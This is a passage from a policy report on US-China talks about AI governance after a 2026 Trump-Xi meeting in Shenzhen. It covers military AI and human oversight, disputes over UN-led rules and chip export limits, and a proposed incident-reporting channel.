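Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He referred once to "any military decisions" and once to "major" operations, and the second wording would leave much more room for autonomous weapons. The position he described goes beyond a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

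The two governments also disagree about how AI should be governed globally. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)), and in July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). This approach may give those countries more of a voice, though Beijing has not offered to let the UN inspect Chinese developers. It also gives China a way to win support at the UN, where Washington has chosen not to compete for it.

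Chips remain the biggest dispute. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting them to Chinese companies the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The dispute makes a limit on training unlikely soon. An incident channel requires much less of either side, because each can use it without slowing down or revealing how its models work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle who staffs the channel and which incidents each country must report.
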